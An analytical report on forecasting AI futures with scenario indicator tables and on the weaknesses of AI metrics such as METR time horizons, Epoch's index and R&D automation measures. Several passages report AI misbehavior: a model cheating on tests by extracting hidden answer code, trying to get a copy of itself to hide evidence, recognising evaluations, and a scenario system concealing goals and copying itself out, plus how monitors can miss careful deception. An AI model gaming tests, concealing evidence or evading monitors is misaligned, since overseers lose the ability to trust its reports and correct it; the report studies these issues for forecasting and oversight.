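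The points are a rough substitute for likelihood ratios, which makes the method easier to use with people who dislike putting numbers on their beliefs. But an indicator can have a high total because it rules out one of three scenarios, even if it doesn't help distinguish the other two, which may be the ones that require different plans.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of table does not make analysts' probability estimates more accurate. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in Heuer's method with untrained colleagues. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers corrected inconsistent probabilities mathematically and averaged several analysts' answers. This suggests using the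 table to choose indicators and combining the evidence mathematically.

### How the UK government made its scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science on June 15, 2026, offers officials five scenarios for AI in 2030. The office made its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five "critical uncertainties," factors that were both influential and hard to predict, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other for consistency left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

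The office rewrote the scenarios for the 2026 edition and added a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without laying off many people. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than today's.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
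|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labor displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI affects the economy less than people expected. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does from 2029, and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, and the leading system has hidden goals that its developers did not intend.

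Some scenarios score too similarly on an indicator for it to distinguish them. Security is 4 in both Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, so a good safety record would be consistent with either. Transformation Economy and Take-Off have the same cooperation score and nearly the same adoption score, so those indicators would do little to distinguish them.

The office leaves monitoring to its readers. It declines to estimate how likely each scenario is, and its guidance suggests that departments ask how they would know which future they were moving toward and what they would need to measure. None of the three annexes lists indicators. The closest they come is a table of economic assumptions that compares the pace of adoption with earlier technologies. It uses electrification for Slow Burn, the internet for Open Frontier and smartphones for Augmented Growth, and assumes faster adoption in the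 other two scenarios. An annex also recommends tracking trends in possible technical constraints, such as the growth of computing power, but gives no values that would favor one scenario over another.

Departments can narrow the set of scenarios too far when they adapt it. The health department assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which made sense because it wanted to see how the health service would cope with advanced AI. But a monitoring table with only those three columns would have no place to record evidence that progress was slowing.

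### A table for three of the scenarios

The signs below come mostly from the scenario narratives. The probabilities are invented, and another reader of the same narratives would choose somewhat different ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers.

| Sign, by the end of 2029 | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Decision |
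|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all new software | 90% | 95% | 97% | Strike out |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks are frequent | 90% | 90% | 90% | Strike out |
| Parties or mass protests oppose AI | 85% | 90% | 85% | Strike out |
| AI share prices halve and many AI start-ups fail | 70% | 15% | 10% | Keep |
| AI completes month-long projects with only high-level direction | 10% | 85% | 95% | Keep |
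| Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by over a year | 10% | 75% | 60% | Keep |
| UK unemployment reaches recession levels while growth weakens | 5% | 50% | 5% | Keep |
| The US government gets the best systems months before the public | 5% | 20% | 80% | Keep |

The events in the first three rows would all make headlines. The first, AI writing nearly all code, would not by itself indicate takeoff. It also happens in Slow Burn, because software is easy to check automatically and AI improves fastest at work of that kind.

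The market row combines several developments that a monitor might have listed separately. In Slow Burn, a single market correction in 2028 causes start-ups to fail and credit to tighten, and later cuts in investment hold back safety research. Counting these as three or four separate signs would repeat the error made with the ten signs above.

Unemployment and economic growth together distinguish Transformation Economy from Take-Off better than either does alone. Unemployment is high in both scenarios. In Transformation Economy, growth suffers because lost wages reduce spending and profits go overseas, while in Take-Off the economy grows rapidly despite the job losses.

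The five remaining signs then need sources and checking intervals.

| Sign | Source | Checking interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI shares and start-ups | Stock indexes and records of venture funding | Monthly |
| Month-long projects | Tests by evaluators outside the developers | At each major release |
| Gap between open and closed models | Dates on which each reaches the same scores | Quarterly |
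| Unemployment and growth | Official labor and output statistics | Monthly and quarterly |
| Early government access | Official statements, contracts and press reports | Quarterly |

Suppose an official starts with 50 percent on Slow Burn, 30 percent on Transformation Economy and 20 percent on Take-Off. AI then begins to complete month-long projects. Multiplying each starting figure by its entry in the table gives 0.05, 0.255 and 0.19, and dividing by their sum gives 10, 52 and 38 percent. This is strong evidence against Slow Burn, but it barely changes the odds between the other two. If the US government then takes early access to the best systems, and the two signs are independent within each scenario, the figures become 1, 25 and 74 percent.

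Probabilities of this kind make sense only if exactly one of the alternatives can be true, but the Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will mix them or move from one to another. The official could instead ask which scenario a panel will judge closest to events at the end of 2030, and add a column for "none of these." That column is unpleasant to fill in because it covers every future that nobody described, but without it a surprise has to count in favor of one of the listed scenarios.

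Adding a scenario to the table can also make an indicator less useful. Open Frontier has a market correction in 2028 too, because customers move to cheap open-weight models. With Open Frontier included, a crash would favor the two slow scenarios over the others but do little to distinguish between those two.

Timing is a greater problem. Progress in Slow Burn slows only after 2028, and the most dramatic developments in the other two scenarios begin in 2029. One would therefore expect rapid progress in 2027 under all three. The unemployment figures might confirm Transformation Economy only after many of the job losses had happened, which is too late for a plan meant to soften them.

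The most dangerous feature of Take-Off, that the leading system hides its goals, may give no usable sign. The system's incidents are minor and look isolated, and the fixes appear to work. Officials would see roughly the same pattern in Transformation Economy, where systems are generally safe. The likelihood ratio for this pattern is therefore close to one, and even a careful incident log would do little to separate the two scenarios. Telling them apart would require a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to inspect a system's internal reasoning, but in Take-Off that reasoning has become too opaque to verify.

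### Scenarios that begin the same way

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used sharper definitions to build its scenarios. It reduced 25 candidate factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as achieved when AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. Most of these definitions could become milestones with little rewriting, which is harder with a capability score of 3.

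The team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five scenarios, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is: the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Like the UK office, the centre chose not to assign likelihoods.

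Leaving out "irrelevant" scenarios is reasonable in a planning exercise but hazardous in monitoring. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* omits futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely," but because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. The paper acknowledges that plausibility was not the only criterion for choosing its scenarios. In a table built from the remaining scenarios, the release of a powerful open-weight model would look like evidence of coming misuse because the table would have no column for the harmless version. Anyone who uses these scenarios for monitoring should add back the uneventful ones that were left out.

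Some of the stories share their opening text until a distinctive event, so indicators drawn from the shared part cannot distinguish between them. In both endings of the Plateau, shortages of good data and money hold progress back through 2026. Early in 2027 an invented company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In *A Bright Winter*, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares fall, and society gets used to cheap and useful tools. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, the run succeeds, and a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability that autumn. A group breaks the rival model's safeguards in December, and criminals use the uncensored copies for a wave of automated hacking.

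The text of these endings is the same until the run finishes, so every observation before then has a likelihood ratio of exactly one between them. The result of the run is the first observation that distinguishes them, and it comes about half a year before the attacks. Policymakers in the story notice the success but dismiss it as isolated. An indicator list could have helped them by recording beforehand what a success would imply for open-weight models a few months later.

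The centre also projects two measurements for each scenario, and neither separates the scenarios quickly. One is the computing power used in the largest training run each year. It first grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth then slows at different rates. After one year the two paths differ by a factor of only 1.4, and uncertainty about what companies are training in secret could easily hide that difference. If each year's growth factor is 0.7 times the last in the Plateau and 0.9 times the last in Take-off, as the centre's figures suggest, the gap reaches nearly sixfold after three years, which might be too late for a plan that depended on it.

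The other measurement is the score on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks, where 1 equals a strong reference solution. The centre assumes gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in faster ones. A gain of 0.2 in a year is therefore evidence for a faster scenario, unless it comes from one unusually easy task. But Arms Race and Diplomacy follow the same path until 2027, so the score can't be used to tell them apart before then. A year with little gain is also ambiguous, because the centre expects one after a serious AI incident even in a fast scenario. The centre puts more weight on comparing trends than on any single figure.

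### Whether scenarios help people notice early signs

Research offers only limited support for the claim, often made by people who use scenarios, that having imagined a future makes them quicker to recognize it. *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* reviews attempts to combine scenario planning with horizon scanning, the continuous search for signs of change. Its search over a twenty-year period found 136 papers, of which 22 combined the two methods. Only six of these gave any detail about how to find "weak signals," ambiguous developments that seem minor but may prove very important.

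Ramírez, Österman and Grönquist's comparison of Nokia and the oil company Statoil is one of the better-described cases. The companies drew categories from their scenarios, collected items under each from news, company reports, consumer surveys and employees' opinions, and asked which scenarios had become more likely. The method is close to the one in the table above, but without numbers. Nokia later lost its phone business, but neither that nor a success at Statoil would prove much about the method, because nobody knows what either company would have noticed without its scenarios.

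The review reports no controlled test of whether scenarios help analysts spot important news. Researchers could give some analysts a set of scenarios and others only the background facts, show both groups the same stream of news, and compare how quickly each group picks out the important items and how many false alarms it raises. Experiments on scenario planning have more often measured things like the quality of decisions.

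Scenarios may also make people less observant. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that they encourage managers to wait for the events they have imagined and so miss others. People who write scenarios also tend to build them from recent experience. Scanning without scenarios, however, gives people too much information and no guide to what matters.

The review's remedy is to start from extreme outcomes. A group imagines the best and worst plausible results for each of its organization's main objectives. It then traces each extreme back through its causes, looks for a second route to the same result, and asks whether the result could be more extreme. The earliest causes in each chain become "flags" to watch.

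A British university tried this after the Brexit referendum. Its staff first imagined a severe financial loss caused by a poor teaching rating and fewer overseas students. They then thought of a second route, in which the government would collapse and a new one would abolish tuition fees and replace them with too little public money. That would bankrupt some universities, a worse outcome than the one they had started from. Their flags included a stalemate in the Brexit talks and a lost by-election. The exercise widened what the staff were prepared to watch for, but it is one case with no comparison group.

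Its flags would still have to pass the table's test. Like the early milestones in the laboratory example, the earliest causes give more lead time but weaker evidence. Governments, for example, lose by-elections without collapsing. In the review's other example, an imagined British mortgage lender in 2007 works back from a fall in house prices to borrowers who cannot pay. Missed payments are a good flag in hindsight, but a bank watching them in 2007 would also have needed to know how often they rise without a crash.

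### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterward, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 percent. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more susceptible to this error than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one idea. The foxes could easily imagine how each story could come true, and they raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

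Earlier work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows the same effect in a simpler form. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although adding a condition cannot make an event more probable. The invasion gave a reason for suspending relations, which made the whole scenario easier to believe.

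A scenario such as Take-Off depends on many conditions. If it needed only six, and each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be less than 12 percent. The Government Office for Science does not claim otherwise, but its readers supply their own probabilities just after reading a vivid narrative. Making the columns add up to 100 percent, with "none of these" included, corrects the total. Writing down the starting probabilities from one-line summaries, before anybody reads the full stories, may reduce the narratives' influence on the estimates.

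A scenario's details can also distort the probabilities in the table. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Someone filling in the table might give such a leak a 90 percent chance under Take-Off because the scenario describes it. But a takeoff with a deceptive system could happen in many ways, and in most of them, perhaps, nobody would write such a memo or it would never leak. If the leak has a 20 percent chance across all those versions and a 5 percent chance in Transformation Economy, its likelihood ratio is 4, rather than the 18 that the 90 percent estimate would give. The absence of a leak would also be much weaker evidence against Take-Off than that estimate implies.

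## AI indicators in use and their faults

AI indicators have measurement errors, some large enough to change which scenario a reading supports. The most watched indicators cover AI capability, the automation of AI research, the compute and money going into AI, the use of AI in the economy, and unsafe behavior by AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR produces its time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, from software tasks in three steps.

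1. Skilled people attempt each task in a suite. METR treats the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and METR records each success or failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve can be written as

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Take an invented model with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1. It has a 50 percent chance on a four-hour task, 80 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on a 16-hour task, so its 50 percent horizon is four hours and its 80 percent horizon is one hour.

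Which success rate to use depends on the concern. An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the horizon at 80 percent success or higher. A hacker who can try the same attack many times needs only one success, so even the horizon at 20 percent would matter to the defender.

The hours in a model's horizon are the time a human would need for a task, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. People often misread them as the time an AI system can keep running. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

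Planners care most about the trend. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. From 16 hours, the horizon would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one. Someone whose plan takes 18 months to carry out needs to know which rate is right, because at the faster one the horizon would reach 160 hours before the plan was finished.

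### Where the time horizon stops working

The curve needs tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and only five take people longer than 16 hours. A model that completes all the shorter tasks and three of the five will get a much longer horizon than one that completes two, and luck could easily explain the difference.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's task suite. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites as a sign of how capable the model is. But a lower bound cannot show whether growth in time horizons has sped up or slowed, which is what people most want to learn from the series.

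Another problem is that models can cheat on the tests. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

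| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each rule has a bias. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a number, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

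METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was reasonable, but it is not fresh evidence that the trend is continuing.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler points out that METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and that METR has to estimate the length of tasks nobody completed. Including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the task times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation,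 because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

The curve also assumes that a task gets steadily harder for AI each time the human time it takes doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. The horizon is therefore better for comparing models of similar ability than for measuring how far AI has come since 2019.

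### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR published an update on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

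The results were worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble deciding what research is worth doing, so they are directly relevant to whether AI could run a research program without people. They are also hard to track over time, because a result of zero useful evaluations doesn't show whether the next generation of models will produce one or fifty.

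The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the problem is much broader. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

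The workplace figures are important evidence, but they have their own bias because people choose what to delegate. As people come to trust an agent, they are likely to give it harder jobs and vaguer instructions, which holds down its success rate even while it improves. METR's suite avoids this by keeping the tasks fixed. For a scenario in which AI takes over research, the workplace figures are more relevant than METR's, but a slow rise in them is weaker evidence of slow progress than Naam suggests.

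### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less sensitive to the limits of any one test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This lets it compare models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Epoch put OpenAI's newest model at 167, up from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

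An increase in that slope would be an early warning that progress was speeding up. The index's main fault is that its points have no meaning outside the scale. Nobody knows what a model at 180 could do that a model at 167 could not. The index is also biased toward tasks that a computer can score, because all forty of its benchmarks share that bias and combining them does not remove it.

### How much AI research AI does

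Sarma and colleagues say that AI speeding up AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index for its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale that the index uses, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

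Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work. Its AI model, Claude, led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of that work, and had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Yet Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

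The two findings fit together because a project takes as long as its slowest parts allow. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else went at its old pace, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Adding some made-up speeds for the rest gives a fuller picture. Suppose AI leaves 10 percent of the work at its old speed, makes the 64 percent on which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast, and makes the 26 percent it leads three times as fast:

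> speed-up = 1 / (0.10/1 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.26/3) ≈ 1.6

The calculation probably overstates AI's contribution. Some of the work AI leads may be extra experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, and a training run takes just as long whether a person or an AI planned it. Progress may also be getting harder, in which case some of the automation only maintains the previous pace.

METR soon produced a higher estimate. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees from August 12 to October 29, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence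 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, a score that had been rising 10 points a year would then rise 19 points a year.

METR's overall estimate was roughly double the earlier pace, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty. The September estimate of at least 1.5 times is compatible with these figures. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

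Those unreleased models strongly affect the interpretation. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. So an outsider using the best public data in October could have reached a different conclusion from someone inside the company.

The ratio of 1.9 also depends on the earlier period used for comparison, and METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be about 1.5. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

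Employees' estimates are much less useful. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already objected to relying on a staff survey. It added that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it, so an indicator triggered only by full automation would come too late.

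The measure has already mattered for a formal judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Compute, spending and RAND's ratings

Compute and spending are easier to observe than research inside a company, because chips, data centers and investment leave traces in public accounts. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on capital projects, up 77 percent from 2025, and Alphabet and Amazon later raised their plans. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier model at $100 million to $1 billion. Growth in these figures is a sign that larger models are coming, often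 a year or more before anyone trains them, because data centers take time to build.

In the RAND study, Sarma and colleagues rated six signals of how soon AGI might arrive.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | More compute does not guarantee more capability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are not a representative group |
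| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | A new way of building AI could break them |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

(Scaling laws are the regular relationships that researchers have found between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it.)

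A "high" rating describes how consistent and independent a signal is, and explicitly not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. The ratings are also judgments from a literature review that language models drafted and people checked. They may still be right, but this is a reason to read them as a summary of common opinion rather than as measurements.

The rating for forecasts moving earlier is the hardest to defend. Surveys, prediction markets and models of compute growth have all moved toward earlier dates, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. But the same study warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They also look at the same benchmark results, so the agreement may be another case of many signs with one cause.

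In its work at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Someone monitoring only compute would have seen nothing unusual during a year in which the pace of one company's progress may have doubled. Compute and investment can therefore be rated highly as indicators and still be poor at detecting the feedback loop that distinguishes a rapid scenario from a gradual one.

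### Economic use

Data on economic use show how far AI has spread beyond the companies that build it, and can give early warning of job losses or growing dependence on AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Because the Census question is yes-or-no, a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated a department.

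AI companies can see in more detail how their models are used. In a 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface was automation, meaning that the customer handed over a task instead of working through it with Claude. The share was about half on the Claude website. A rise in this share could be an early sign of job losses, but the data cover only one company's customers, who are early adopters. A later edition found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, so the broad pattern behind METR's curve also appears in ordinary work.

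Labor market indicators are slow and ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues cite research from Denmark that found minimal labor market effects through early 2024. One would expect this result if AI were of little use, but also if it were very useful and firms needed years to reorganize around it, as they did with electricity. In the rapid scenario, most of the change happens inside AI companies first, so stable employment statistics would be almost no evidence against it.

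### Unsafe behavior that people have observed

Records of AI systems deceiving users, breaking rules or evading controls help show whether developers can control what they build. METR's cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is one such measure, and Anthropic began publishing another in September 2026. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents work at any one time. In August, the monitor analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

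This share is small, but it amounts to more than 20,000 blocked decisions in a month. A second monitor reviews activity afterward and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of them. The published rate depends heavily on what the monitors count as suspicious. If Anthropic made its monitor stricter, the rate could double without any change in Claude's behavior.

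A more serious problem is that a model that has learned to avoid detection can look like one that behaves well. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might be hiding it. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

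METR's reassurance seems only partly justified. Catching clumsy misbehavior doesn't show that a monitor can catch careful misbehavior, and a system seeking power would have more reason to be careful. But METR is right that a falling rate is ambiguous, for the same reason that an incident log would do little to separate Take-Off from Transformation Economy. Companies could make the rate more informative by planting examples of well-hidden misbehavior and publishing how many the monitor caught. A falling rate would be stronger evidence that misbehavior had declined if the monitor was still catching 95 percent of the planted cases.

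### Tests that become too easy or leak

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months and then can no longer distinguish the best models. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and reached saturation fifteen months later.

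When a benchmark saturates, the usual remedy is a harder test, but that eventually saturates too. Sarma and colleagues cited FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a benchmark designed to resist saturation for much longer. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that tier and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

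Longer tasks postpone the problem but are increasingly expensive to time. Having five skilled people complete a task that takes four working weeks requires 800 hours of expert labor, and a useful suite needs dozens of such tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, the tasks may be too short by the time people finish them. Evaluators can save money by estimating human times instead of measuring them, but this brings back the uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in the existing suite.

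Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions or answers during training. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 percent of the time. It would have been very unlikely to do that from knowledge of the subject alone.

The remedies are to keep questions secret, write new ones every month, or have a computer generate them during the test. Secret questions work well as long as they stay secret. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it didn't. New questions avoid this problem but make scores harder to compare,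 since a higher score in June than in May may only mean that June's questions were easier. Reusing some questions from month to month would help, but it would expose them for longer.

### When developers aim at the measure

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. In 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the public release. Sarma and colleagues also report that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers announce.

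Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check. Progress will therefore tend to be fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, even if nobody cheats, and a forecast based on those tasks will be too optimistic about other tasks.

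Independent testing under fixed conditions deals with the first problem fairly well. For example, a leaderboard's operators can test only the public version of a model. The second problem requires tasks that people have to judge, such as those METR sought in its request for new evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI evaluations, welcomed METR's move but said much more work was needed. Human judges are slow and disagree with one another. Their verdicts can also become training data, so developers may eventually optimize for judged tasks too, though it would take longer.

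Measures of automation can become targets as well. A company has a reason to rate borderline tasks as AL4 if investors reward a high share of AI-led research, or as AL3 if regulators act on a high share. Skewing the ratings would be harder if the index were tied to fixed examples of each level and outsiders rated a random sample of the work.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. The resulting errors would be falsely reassuring, because a model that hid its abilities would make a capability indicator read too low, and one that behaved better under observation would make a safety indicator look too good.

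One remedy is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since punishing a model for writing down bad intentions could teach it to leave them out. Another remedy is to make tests more realistic, though a capable model may still notice small differences from real use.

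Monitoring models during real work is more promising, because there is no test for them to detect. METR concluded that ordinary pre-release testing cannot check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Even then, a model may detect that its developer is monitoring it.

### Data that only companies have

Companies hold the data on unreleased models, their own research and most incidents. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, predicted that the gap between what companies and governments know would widen unless governments built their own capacity to measure AI. They suggested tracking research papers, benchmarks and commercially available systems, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information. That limit was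 sensible in 2021, but by 2026 it would have excluded unreleased models' scores, and the acceleration at Anthropic was hard to see without them.

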